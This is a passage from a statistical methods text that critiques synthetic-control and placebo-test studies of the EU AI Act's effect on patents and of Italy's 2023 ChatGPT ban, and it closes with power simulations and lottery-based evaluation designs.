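Every method in this section relies on the past to show how the treated unit would have behaved without the rule. After a new kind of shock, the past is no longer a reliable guide. In the factor model introduced at the start, $\lambda_t$ measures how much a jurisdiction's unobserved characteristics matter at a given time. Suppose one characteristic is exposure to AI, which hardly mattered until a new product appeared. Differences in exposure had little effect on the earlier data, so the weights could fit well even if the treated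 unit's exposure was 3 and its synthetic control's was 1. If $\lambda_t$ then rises by 2.5, the gap between their outcomes widens by 5 even without the rule.

Suppose there are 12 quarters before the law and four after, as in the SB 53 timetable, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the shock arrives as the law comes into force, and that the law has no effect.

- An in-time placebo finds no problem, because the shock came after every false date. A test that assumes a random date would probably rank the actual date first.
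- The conformal test sees four unusually large residuals at the end of the series. If the weights don't absorb the shock, the p-value is 0.063 with cyclic shifts, the smallest possible, and far below 0.05 with all orderings.
- A prediction interval is centred near 5, but its width reflects errors that rarely exceeded 2 before the law, so it will usually exclude zero.
- The three estimates in the cross-fitted t-test are all close to 5 and differ from one another by only about 0.5, which gives an interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.5.
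- Spruk's straight-line interval runs from about 1.2 to 8.8.

More data from before the law would not help, since they would estimate the noise more precisely and still contain no information about exposure.

A shock that prompts the law can cause the opposite error. AI hiring in the treated jurisdiction might surge, leading legislators to respond, and the surge might then end by itself. A straight line fitted to the surge would predict further growth, so the slowdown would appear in Spruk's estimate as an effect of the law.

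Koo and Guo offer a partial remedy for relationships that change after the start date. They consider every set of weights that fits the earlier data within a chosen tolerance, compute the effect each implies, and report the effect closest to zero. If the correct later weights are in this set, a non-zero result has the right sign. But the weights must still be non-negative and sum to one, and if the shock hits the treated jurisdiction harder than it hits any donor, there may be no correct weights of that kind.

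Spruk's framework includes an allowance $L$ for a sudden shift in the gap at the start date, and he says the data cannot separate such a shift from a constant policy effect. The allowance widens the interval by $L$ on each side. In the example, the interval includes zero once $L$ reaches 1.2 jobs per 100,000 workers. An evaluator can report that figure next to the breakdown curvature, and readers can compare it with how far the most AI-exposed donors moved in the same quarters.

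## Judging a study of the EU AI Act and patents

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, applies the placebo test to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Green Deal and the AI Act. It uses data on 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. For the AI Act, it counts "core AI" patents, about 102,000 applications in the classes for neural networks, knowledge-based systems and machine learning.

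The study builds a synthetic EU from 11 donors: the United States, Japan, South Korea, China, Switzerland, Israel, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom, Norway and Taiwan. The outcome is a share of patents in the field that each policy targets.

| | GDPR | Green Deal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date used | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
| Synthetic EU | US 0.70, Japan 0.30 | US 1.00 | US 0.50, UK 0.22, South Korea 0.19, Switzerland 0.10 |
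| Typical error before the start date | 0.030 | 0.122 | 0.050 |
| Estimated effect, percentage points | −4.6 | +12.4 | +3.8 |
| Placebo rank | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| p-value | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.583 |

### The size of the error and the meaning of the share

The errors and the effects appear to be in different units. Tomić and Dragičević call the Green Deal's error of 0.122 a poor fit, which makes sense only if it means 12.2 percentage points. The AI Act's error of 0.050 is then 5.0 points, which their table labels a good fit although it is larger than the estimated effect of 3.8 points. Because there is only one year after the start date, the prediction-error ratio is $(3.8/5.0)^2$, or 0.58, so the EU was closer to its synthetic version in 2021 than it typically had been before the Act was proposed.

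The study does not interpret its Green Deal estimate because no mixture of donors could match the EU's existing lead in green technology. That is the right decision, and the AI estimate needs similar caution.

Tomić and Dragičević also do not define the denominator of the "core-AI share". Their other figures rule out the natural reading, which is the percentage of a jurisdiction's patent applications that concern core AI. They report that US inventors were responsible for 102.3 of the core-AI applications by EU applicants in 2021, or 7.5% of the total, so the total was about 1,360. A gap of +3.8 points requires an EU share of at least 3.8%, so EU applicants would have had to file fewer than 36,000 applications in all fields that year, and they file far more.

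The outcome may instead be each jurisdiction's share of all core-AI applications. Any effect on the EU's share then also affects the donors, because the shares add up to 100%. Suppose the EU gained three points, half from the United States and half from countries with no weight in the synthetic EU. If the United States had a weight of 0.5, the synthetic EU would fall by 0.75 points, and the gap would be 3.75 points instead of three. A fall in American filings in Europe would also raise the EU's share, even if European companies invented nothing more. If the Act made Europe a less attractive market for American AI companies, this could therefore look like a benefit to European innovation.

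### Twelve units

With 12 units, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, so no result could have been significant at the 5% level. The same is true of the GDPR and Green Deal tests. Even if the EU had ranked first, the evidence would have been weaker than a p-value of 0.083 suggests, because the EU was much more likely than Norway or Taiwan to pass the first comprehensive AI law.

But the EU ranked seventh for the AI Act, so the floor isn't what prevented a significant result. Even with a hundred donors like these 11, the result would not have been significant. The leave-two-out test would not have helped either. If refitting left the ranking unchanged, that test's p-value would be 0.82 for the AI Act and 0.35 for the GDPR.

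Tomić and Dragičević call their p-values one-sided but don't name the statistic they ranked or the direction they tested. If they ranked the units from the largest fall to the largest rise, seventh place means that six donors did worse than the EU. If they ranked prediction-error ratios, it means only that six donors departed further from their earlier fit than the EU did, in either direction.

The study does not report a confidence set, which would show which effects are compatible with the data. With 12 units, 92% is the highest level at which such a set can be bounded. If the study ranked ratios and the largest donor ratio was 4, a modest figure, the 92% set would run from about −6 to +14 points, provided that the EU had no weight in the donors' synthetic controls. A reader could not then rule out a substantial fall in the EU's share.

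### A start date before any duty applied

*The EU's First Mover Advantage as it Proposes a New Regulatory "System"* (Kirch, Pearce and Dayanim, 2021) dates the European Commission's proposal to 21 April 2021. The later dates come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the prohibitions.

| Date | Step |
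|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | Final text appears in the Official Journal |
| 2 February 2025 | Eight prohibited practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 29 May 2026 | Council and Parliament adopt an amendment that postpones the high-risk rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
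| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material; a transparency duty for some content generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |

The AI estimate covers only 2021, which ended more than three years before the first duties began, so it measures the response to a proposal. The high-risk rules, which will probably cost companies the most, still did not apply in December 2026. The 2026 amendment postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment did little more than provide extra time.

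A proposal can change behaviour, so 2021 is a defensible start date for a study of anticipation. But data from 2021 alone are a poor test of anticipation, because almost a third of the year had passed before the proposal appeared. Inventors also often file at a national office first and then have 12 months to file in Europe while keeping the earlier date, so many 2021 applications described inventions from 2020.

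Tomić and Dragičević's own explanation implies that even 2021 is too late a start date. They argue that companies responded to the EU's AI strategy of 2018, ethics guidelines of 2019 and White Paper of 2020. When they moved the start date three years earlier as a check, they found what they call anticipation. If the fitting period was 2016–2020, as in their growth comparison, and companies responded from 2018, three of its five years already include the effect. The prediction-error ratio then cannot exceed about 1.7, however large the effect. An effect at the false date could also mean that the EU was already diverging from its donors for other reasons, which would undermine the 2021 estimate too.

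### Subsidies and exposed donors

Tomić and Dragičević list the public funding that accompanied the AI Act: the €43 billion Chips Act, about €15.3 billion for the digital and industrial part of the Horizon Europe research programme, and the Digital Europe Programme. When they put regulation and industrial policy in the same regression, the two had a correlation above 0.95 and the estimates became unstable. They conclude that EU-wide data cannot separate the effects of the two, and describe the AI result as their combined effect.

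That description is fair, but it does not answer the question in the paper's title. An estimate of +3.8 points could come from subsidies that added six points and a law that removed about two. Even as a combined effect, the estimate is hard to interpret, because the Chips Act did not become law until September 2023 and could have affected patents in 2021 only through anticipation. The European Commission now also counts its AI Factories and two later support programmes as part of the same package, so a study that extends the data beyond 2021 would have to account for more subsidies.

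The donors are also a problem. The United Kingdom, with a weight of 0.22, applied EU law until the end of 2020. British, Swiss, Korean and American companies that sell AI systems in the EU must follow the Act there, so the proposal for the Act could have changed their research too. It is unclear how far such effects will spread. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the expectation that the Act will set the global standard with the view that it is one approach among several. South Korea passed its own AI law in December 2024, and China introduced rules for algorithms in 2022. Neither affects the 2021 estimate directly, but both would limit the donor pool for a longer study.

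Two donors in the GDPR test were subject to the GDPR. The United Kingdom was still a member state when the regulation took effect in May 2018, and Norway applies it as a member of the European Economic Area. Neither received any weight in the synthetic EU, but both count in the ranking. Dropping them leaves ten units, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. If dropping them didn't change the other units' ratios, the EU would rank between first and third, with a p-value between 0.10 and 0.30.

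### The claim and the evidence for it

Tomić and Dragičević describe their work as "the first systematic empirical test, and rejection" of the belief that EU regulation stifles innovation. In their methods section, they base the causal argument on the synthetic control and on a statistical breakdown of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. After reporting the placebo results, however, they say they treat synthetic control as only one strand of evidence. This caution is justified because a p-value of 0.583 gives no reason to think that the Act's proposal changed patenting, but does not show that the proposal had no effect. Their claim of rejection therefore depends on the other evidence.

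In the study's most direct comparison, core-AI patent applications in 2021 were 97.9% above the 2016–2020 average in the EU and 78.6% above it in the United States. This is evidence against the claim that the proposal made European AI patenting collapse. It is much weaker evidence against a slowdown, because the whole field was growing quickly. If a law cut growth from 140% to 98%, applications would still rise.

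The result also depends on which countries and years are compared. Applications from the rest of the world grew by 102.3%, faster than the EU's. In Tomić and Dragičević's own table, EU growth was below that of the rest of the world for all three policies, although they write that the EU did not lag the United States or other comparators. Judging from their figures on inventors, core-AI applications fell in 2022 by about 11% in the EU and about 2% in the United States. Including 2022 shrinks the EU's lead over the United States from 19 points to roughly 10, though some late applications may be missing from that year's figures, so they are only weak evidence of a downturn.

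To check that the growth was not in trivial patents, the study repeats the comparison on a "high-quality" subset. There, the EU's AI lead grows slightly and its GDPR deficit turns into a lead. A patent qualifies if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors come from at least three countries. If member states count separately, a joint application by a French and a German company passes, while one by companies in California and Texas does not. The measure captures international collaboration, which is easier in a union of 27 countries and may have little to do with quality.

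The evidence for the earlier policy signals comes from a regression of EU patent counts on a running total of EU policy documents about AI from 2005 to 2023. Each extra document is associated with about 52% more core-AI patents, after accounting for a steady time trend. That is far too large to be a plausible effect of one policy document. Both series rose sharply as the technology improved, and governments write more about a technology when it is booming. The regression has no comparison country to help separate the effect of policy from the effect of the boom.

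The breakdown of research spending uses data from 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. It attributes 1.7% of the gap between the EU and the United States to regulation, with an interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. It measures regulation with the OECD's index of product market regulation, which describes general barriers to competition and contains no information about a proposed AI law. The calculation also holds constant the size of the high-tech sector and the supply of venture capital, though regulation might reduce innovation by shrinking them.

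The study also presents total research spending as independent support for its patent results. As a share of GDP, this spending rose by 4.4% in the EU between 2018–2020 and 2021–2023, and by 10.5% in the United States. These figures hardly support the finding that the EU outperformed the United States, and AI is only a small part of the total. They also don't show that the Act slowed European research, since the gap had been widening since 2005.

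The GDPR result deserves more attention than it gets. Tomić and Dragičević consider the GDPR their cleanest test of regulation because no matching subsidies came with it. It is also the only one of their three cases with a negative estimate, and it ranked higher than the other two. The estimate is not significant, and their own checks raise doubts about it: the EU's privacy patents may already have been on a different path before 2018, and the GDPR also appeared to affect green patents, which it does not regulate. Still, an evaluator who relied on this case, the best identified of the three, would have more reason to suspect a harmful effect than to reject one.

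### Other outcomes and other studies

Patents are also only indirectly related to what the Act regulates. The law firm GJE points out in *Navigating innovation* that the Act governs the deployment and use of AI systems, not what can be patented. A company could keep patenting while delaying a product in Europe or moving a planned office elsewhere.

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined outcomes closer to the product in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*. They used six years of data to compare approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, patent filings and venture funding before and after the Act's announcement. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that average values differed between EU and non-EU countries in OECD data. This agrees with the placebo result for patents. But medical devices already needed approval under other laws, and the Act's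 rules for AI in regulated products do not apply until August 2028.

Investment could respond sooner than patents, and the evidence on the GDPR suggests it may also respond differently. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* shows US investors' monthly deals in American ventures rising from about 200 in 2014 to 350 after the regulation, while their deals in EU ventures fell from around 80 to 50. The chart alone cannot establish that the GDPR was responsible. Start-up creation could also react quickly to a proposal, since founders can choose where to register. But a study that compares only the EU and the United States has two jurisdictions, even if it includes tens of thousands of start-ups. A shock that affected all European founders at once, such as a fall in local venture funding, would look the same as an effect of the Act.

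Share prices suit the April 2021 proposal date better than annual patent counts do, because investors can react within days. The International Monetary Fund working paper *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026) finds that companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns around that date. It attributes the higher returns to these companies' experience with EU rules.

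These studies are compatible because they measure different things. The working paper compares companies with each other, so its finding would hold even if the Act hurt every company, as long as it hurt those with EU experience least. The finding also suggests that the EU's share of AI patents could rise because the proposal gave established European companies an advantage over foreign rivals, even if total innovation did not increase.

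## Judging studies of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban

Italy's ban on ChatGPT has much clearer dates than the AI Act. On 30 March 2023 the president of the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order. It temporarily limited the data processing behind ChatGPT in Italy, as Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March and restored access on 28 April. Users in the rest of the EU kept the service throughout.

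### Why this ban is easier to evaluate

Hardly anyone could have anticipated the ban. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, report that no press article had suggested it was coming. So the pre-ban data contain almost no early responses, unlike the data from before SB 53. The ban also lasted only four weeks, so other policies had little time to affect the results.

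Selection on trends is also less of a worry. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that the regulator was enforcing privacy law, not reacting to the economic effects of ChatGPT. A privacy complaint seems unlikely to be linked to trends in Italian software output. Something else could still have affected that output during the same weeks.

The ban lasted about a month, so developers may have postponed work until ChatGPT returned. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the effects of a permanent law.

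The end of the ban was less surprising than its start. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set seven conditions for lifting the order, with a deadline of 30 April. The authority announced them the next day in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), so users had more than two weeks' notice that access might return. The service came back with an age check and new ways to object to the use of personal data. According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI extended some of the new information to users outside Italy, so the service also changed slightly in the donor countries.

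### Searches for ways around the ban

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) is the study closest to an ordinary synthetic control. It examines whether Italians looked for ways to reach ChatGPT despite the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. Tor's "bridges" are unlisted entry points that are harder to block than its ordinary ones.

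The data cover 25 EU countries, including Italy, on the 20 weekdays from 13 March to 7 April. The method is a generalised synthetic control, which estimates a factor model from the donor countries instead of choosing non-negative weights for them. It then uses Italy's data from before the ban to estimate how strongly Italy responds to each common factor, and predicts what Italy's outcomes would have been without the ban.

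| Outcome | Estimated change in Italy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| VPN searches, first working day | +52.2 points | – |
| VPN searches, average over five days | +20.6 points | – |
| Tor bridge users, average over five days | +0.094 in logs, or about 10% | 0.039 |
| Ordinary Tor users, average over five days | +0.006 in logs, or about 0.6% | 0.856 |

Google scales each country's series to its own peak during the period, so the 52.2-point increase was about half the height of Italy's peak. It does not mean that half of all Italian searches were about VPNs.

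### What the parametric bootstrap assumes

The p-values come from a three-step parametric bootstrap, a simulation method that the political scientist Yiqing Xu proposed in 2017 for studies with few treated units.

1. Treat each donor in turn as if it had been banned, predict its outcomes from the other donors, and record the prediction errors.
2. Create many artificial data sets with no effect. Each donor gets its predicted path plus randomly drawn model residuals, and Italy gets its predicted path plus the prediction errors of a randomly drawn donor.
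3. Estimate the "effect" in each artificial data set. The spread of these estimates shows how large an effect chance could produce.

The first step resembles a placebo test. The bootstrap assumes that the factor model is correct, that errors are independent across countries, and that Italy's errors follow the same distribution as the donors'. Unlike a placebo test, it does not assume that every country was equally likely to impose the ban. Drawing a country's whole series of errors at once preserves any dependence between days.

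A placebo test on 25 countries cannot give a p-value below 1/25, or 0.04, so the bootstrap p-value of 0.039 for Tor bridges is slightly below the placebo minimum. The bootstrap can go lower because it combines the donors' errors in many ways, but it still estimates Italy's possible errors from 24 donors. Kreitmeir and Raschky do not report where Italy would rank, and one donor with a larger ratio than Italy's would raise the placebo p-value to 0.08. A leave-two-out test would also be feasible, with 276 matches and a proven 4% ceiling on the false-positive rate for any p-value cutoff below 1/24.

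The assumption of equal error distributions is doubtful because Tor use probably fluctuates more in small countries such as Malta than in Italy. Using their errors to estimate Italy's noise would overstate it and make the p-value too large. In the Google data, if Italy's peak came on 3 April, the scaling would shrink all its earlier values and make its pre-ban noise look smaller than that of countries without such a spike.

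The researchers also tested two Tor measures and found an effect on only one. A simple correction for two tests doubles the p-value to 0.078, so the Tor result is weak evidence by itself. The VPN result is more convincing because searches jumped on the first working day of the ban and faded over the next three. It's hard to think of another Italian event that would have produced that pattern.

### Thousands of users in three countries

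The same paper also measured the output of 8,193 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. The main outcome was whether a developer published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install.

Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the probability of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days, from an average of 2.4%. The claim that the ban halved output comes from this result. But the three other measures of activity did not change significantly for these users, and none of the four did for users without an organisation. With about 960 affiliated users in Italy, the estimate amounts to about 23 fewer user-days with a release over the two days. A few teams postponing a release could account for much of that.

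The standard error is 0.5 points, so the result is significant at the 5% level. Kreitmeir and Raschky clustered their standard errors by user, which allows one person's activity on different days to be related but treats different people as independent. But developers in the same country share holidays, strikes and news. French unions, for example, held a national strike on 28 March 2023, one of the study's two pre-ban days.

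Suppose each country experiences a shock that changes all its users' release probability by the same amount between the two periods. If the two control countries count equally, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\sigma_c^2\left(1+\frac12\right) + \sigma_u^2\left(\frac1{n_I}+\frac1{n_C}\right),$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the national shock, $\sigma_u$ that of individual changes, and $n_I$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of Italian and control users. Clustering by user captures only the second term. The table takes its square root to be the reported 0.5 points and shows how often a nominal 5% test would reject when the ban had no effect.

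| Standard deviation of national shock | True standard error | False positives | False positives with 100 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 points | 5% | 5% |
| 0.25 points | 0.59 points | 9% | 75% |
| 0.5 points | 0.79 points | 22% | 87% |
| 1 point | 1.32 points | 46% | 94% |

Adding users makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the reported standard error but not the national shocks. The estimate of −1.2 points stops being significant once $\sigma_c$ reaches 0.29 points, about an eighth of the average release probability. Three countries are too few to estimate $\sigma_c$ reliably, and a placebo test across them could not give a p-value below 1/3.

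### Conflicting results for developers

Two later studies covered many more users but hardly any more countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced their earlier paper with a broader analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed developers for 16 weeks in *Beyond Code*.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
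|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Control countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 2 working days before, 2 after | 4 working days before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Overall result | Releases halved among affiliated users | No significant change in output; fewer issues closed | Productivity down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | No significant fall in releases | Output up 8%, significant only at 10% | Productivity down 15.2% |
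| Smallest possible placebo p-value | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The first team's 2024 paper found no significant overall change in output, so an evaluator should no longer cite the halving of output as that team's finding. The paper's only significant overall result was that Italians closed fewer "issues", GitHub's term for recorded bugs and tasks.

Both overall findings in the 2024 paper depend on the main analysis's assumption that Italy and the control group follow separate straight-line trends, estimated from eight working days. Without those trends, the ban appears to have raised the share of users with any output by 1.2 percentage points, which is significant at the 1% level, and the fall in closed issues disappears. Kreitmeir and Raschky's description of their estimates as stable across these versions does not fit the overall results.

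Their most striking finding is that less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with its mistakes. The strongest evidence is a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the "merge ratio", the share of a user's proposed code changes that projects accepted. The rise remains significant after correcting for testing many outcomes, but that correction does not account for national shocks. The ratio averages only 2.6% for this group, apparently because it counts days without any proposals as zero. It can therefore rise when more people have a change accepted, even if the quality of the proposals stays the same.

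Bonabi and colleagues find the opposite for novices, the quarter of users who joined GitHub most recently. The length of the study cannot explain the disagreement, although they suggest that the 2024 paper covered too short a period to capture the ban's effects. Their own estimate for the first week is a fall of 7.9% relative to the week before the ban, and the 2024 paper compared almost the same two weeks. The two teams used different control countries and measured output differently. The 2024 paper mainly records whether a user did anything on a given day, while the 2025 paper counts actions, so very active users affect its result more.

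### Holidays

The ban began a week before Easter, when countries take different days off. Kreitmeir and Raschky excluded Good Friday, which they describe as a public holiday in all four of their countries, although most people in Italy and France work that day. They kept the day before, which is a holiday in most of Spain. If fewer Spaniards were active that day, Italians would look more productive by comparison. Leaving out each control country in turn, including Spain, made little difference to their results, but that check cannot detect a shock in Italy itself, because Italy is in every comparison.

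The study also repeats the analysis for two weeks without a ban, the week before the ban began and the week before Easter 2022. Only one of the 80 estimates was significant at the 5% level, which is reassuring about the standard errors. But all the estimates for a given week share the same national shocks, so the 80 estimates come from only two draws of those shocks.

The Easter 2022 results also weaken the finding about less experienced developers. Their output measure rose by 1.6 points in Italy relative to the other countries in 2022, compared with 1.9 points during the 2023 ban. The 2022 estimate is not significant, but it comes from a much smaller sample and has a standard error of 1.7 points. Much of the apparent benefit of losing ChatGPT could therefore be an ordinary pre-Easter pattern.

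Bonabi and colleagues control for the number of working days in each country and week. In their estimates, an extra working day raises weekly productivity by 6.9%, slightly more than the whole effect of the ban, so days off that are not public holidays could matter a great deal. The two largest weekly falls attributed to the ban were 7.9% in the week before Easter and 7.4% in the week of 25 April, a public holiday in Italy. The control accounts for that holiday but not for the Monday before it, which many Italians could take off for a four-day weekend because the 25th was a Tuesday in 2023.

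### Circumvention and substitutes

Because people could use VPNs and Tor to get around the ban, the ban's effect differs from the effect of losing access to ChatGPT. The ban's effect includes time spent on circumvention, such as a morning a developer loses to setting up a VPN, even if ChatGPT is of no use to them. Including that time could make an estimate of ChatGPT's value too high, while developers who restore access at once could make it too low. The bias could therefore go either way, although Bonabi and colleagues say that circumvention could lead only to an underestimate.

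They tried to avoid the problem by repeating their analysis with only the first week of the ban, when they thought few people would have adopted VPNs. But in the Google data, VPN searches jumped most on the first working day, and developers probably spent the most time finding a workaround during that first week.

A rough calculation can show whether the estimates are plausible. Suppose 30% of Italian developers used ChatGPT and half of them got around the ban, so that 15% lost access. If these developers had been as productive as everyone else, their output would have had to fall by 43% to lower the total by 6.4%. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, increased completed tasks by about 26%. Losing a gain of that size would reduce output by only 21%. With the same shares, novices' output could fall by 15.2% only if those who lost access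 stopped working completely. Either many more novices relied on ChatGPT, or something else caused part of the fall.

Developers could also have switched to another tool. The 2024 paper says that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues date Claude's European release to May 2024 and, like Bertomeu and colleagues, date Bard's to July 2023. Copilot was available throughout. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects whose languages it did not. Substitution would produce this pattern, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

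### What the lifting of the ban adds

If access to ChatGPT raises output, output should fall when the ban starts and recover when it ends. The recovery helps distinguish the ban's effect from an existing trend. The table shows averages of the weekly productivity estimates from Bonabi and colleagues, which compare Italy with the control countries and set the last week before the ban to 1.

| Period | Italy's relative productivity |
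|---|---|
| First four weeks of the study | 1.042 |
| Last four weeks before the ban | 0.993 |
| Four weeks of the ban | 0.953 |
| Four weeks after the ban | 1.008 |

Italy's relative productivity was already declining before the ban. None of the weekly differences was significant, but a straight line through the eight pre-ban weeks predicts an average of 0.953 during the ban, which is exactly the observed average. If the data had ended on 28 April, an evaluator could not have distinguished the ban's effect from a continuing decline. The same line predicts 0.910 for the four weeks after the ban, but productivity returned to 1.008, which is good evidence against a steady decline.

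An evaluator can use both events by comparing the ban period with the average of equally long periods on either side:

$$\hat\beta = \bar Y_{\text{during}} - \frac{\bar Y_{\text{before}} + \bar Y_{\text{after}}}{2}.$$

A straight-line drift cancels out of this estimate. With four weeks on each side, the estimate is a fall of about 4.8%, smaller than the published 6.4%.

The recovery is weaker evidence against a temporary shock, because output would also have dipped and recovered if Italians had taken more time off in April. Suppose each four-week period has an independent national shock of the same typical size. Comparing the ban period with the average of the periods before and after it, rather than with the earlier period alone, then reduces the variance from these shocks by only a quarter. Even if the ban had no effect, the middle of the three periods would have the lowest output one time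 in three. People could also have postponed work once the authority announced its conditions on 12 April, which would deepen the dip and strengthen the recovery.

Other outcomes did not reverse in the same way. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, during the ban, but found that it rose 9.6% above its pre-ban level after the ban ended. Italians had ChatGPT both before and after the ban, so comparing those periods does not measure the effect of access. The researchers suggest that developers used time saved by ChatGPT to help others, but this does not explain why they had not done so before the ban. The paper's summary still presents the 9.6% as a benefit of access, next to a productivity figure from the start of the ban. A researcher who chooses between the start and end of the ban separately for each outcome has two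 chances to find a significant result.

Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies that were more exposed to generative AI with those that were less exposed, using similar European companies as a further control. The more exposed companies lost about 9% of their market value relative to the others during the ban, with no notable reversal in the two months after access returned. Comparing companies within Italy removes shocks that affect all of them equally, but not shocks to the Italian technology sector.

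A month without ChatGPT is too short to explain a loss of that size. If a company is worth 15 years of profit, losing a month's profit would lower its value by less than 0.6%. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban made investors worry about future regulation, which would explain why prices stayed low. An unrelated but lasting shock to Italian technology companies that began in April would produce the same result.

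A comparison of financial analysts deals with part of this problem. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. Bad news about a company would affect both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference. Italian holidays in April could still explain it.

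## Designing an evaluation that can reach a conclusion

The studies of the AI Act and of Italy's ban began after the event, so the researchers had to use the few comparison countries available. An evaluator who starts before a rule applies can check whether the planned test could detect an effect. A legislature can also change how the rule takes effect.

### Simulating power on past data

Before a rule exists, every jurisdiction's outcomes are outcomes without the rule, so an evaluator can add a known effect to them and see whether the planned test finds it. *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* (2020) did this with opioid overdose rates in American states. It picked 1, 5, 15 or 30 states at random, gave each a random enactment date, and added either no effect or a small, medium or large one. *Autoregressive models for panel data causal inference* (2024) also kept the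 real outcomes and varied which units received the effect, when, and how much it differed between them. For a study of one jurisdiction, the steps are:

1. Choose a false start date that leaves as many later periods as the real study will have, all of them before anyone anticipated the rule.
2. Pick a jurisdiction and add a known effect to its outcomes after the false date.
3. Run the whole planned test, refitting every synthetic control, and record whether it rejects.
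4. Repeat this for every jurisdiction, several false dates and a range of effects, including zero.
5. Report the smallest effect that the test detects in at least 80% of runs, a common standard for adequate power.

Suppose an evaluator plans a placebo test at the 10% level with ten jurisdictions, so the test rejects only if the treated jurisdiction ranks first. The outcome is advertised AI jobs per 100,000 workers, and the figures are invented.

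| Jurisdiction | Mean squared gap before false date | Mean squared gap after | Smallest effect that puts it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Jurisdiction 1 has the largest ratio, 6.0. If each unit's later gaps average zero and no unit has weight in another's synthetic control, an effect of $c$ adds $c^2$ to the later mean squared gap. Jurisdiction 8 therefore ranks first when $(3.2 + c^2)/2.0$ exceeds 6.0, which requires an effect of just under 3 jobs. If an effect of one job is added to each of the ten jurisdictions in turn, two of them rank first, so the power is 20%, barely better than the 10% false-positive rate. Power rises to 50% for an effect of two jobs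 and 80% for three, so the smallest detectable effect is about three jobs.

That average can mislead if the evaluator already knows which jurisdiction will legislate. The effect must reach 5.5 for the test to reject if it is jurisdiction 10, but the test rejects for jurisdiction 1 even when the rule does nothing. The evaluator should report that jurisdiction's figure as well as the average.

The evaluator should not run a significance test if its smallest attainable p-value is above the chosen level, or if the smallest detectable effect is larger than any effect the regulation could plausibly have. Lei and Sudijono proved that a 5% placebo test with eight jurisdictions has no power, so that case needs no simulation. If the test is ruled out, the evaluator can publish the gaps as a description or look for a better design.

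The runs with zero effect are also worth doing because they reveal faults in the method and software. Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues (2026) ran only this kind in *Small Samples and Short Panels*, using simulated data modelled on soda consumption in seven cities and wages in 50 states. They tested synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights past periods as well as donors and matches trends instead of levels. With one treated unit and six donors in the soda simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time. Coverage came close to 95% only with at least 25 donors. They also found that the standard software "vastly underestimated" the method's errors until a colleague supplied a correction.

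The conformal intervals in the same simulations contained the true effect every time. But the data had only six periods, so the p-value could not fall below 1/6 and the test could not have rejected anything. Perfect coverage in a zero-effect simulation may therefore mean that the test has no power.

### Lotteries and staged start dates

A legislature could apply a rule first to a few areas, sectors or companies chosen by lottery. The evaluator would compare the actual draw with every other draw the lottery could have produced. If all draws were equally likely, the p-value can be no smaller than one divided by the number of possible draws.

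| Design | Possible draws | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One of 8 areas | 8 | 0.125 |
| Two of 8 areas | 28 | 0.036 |
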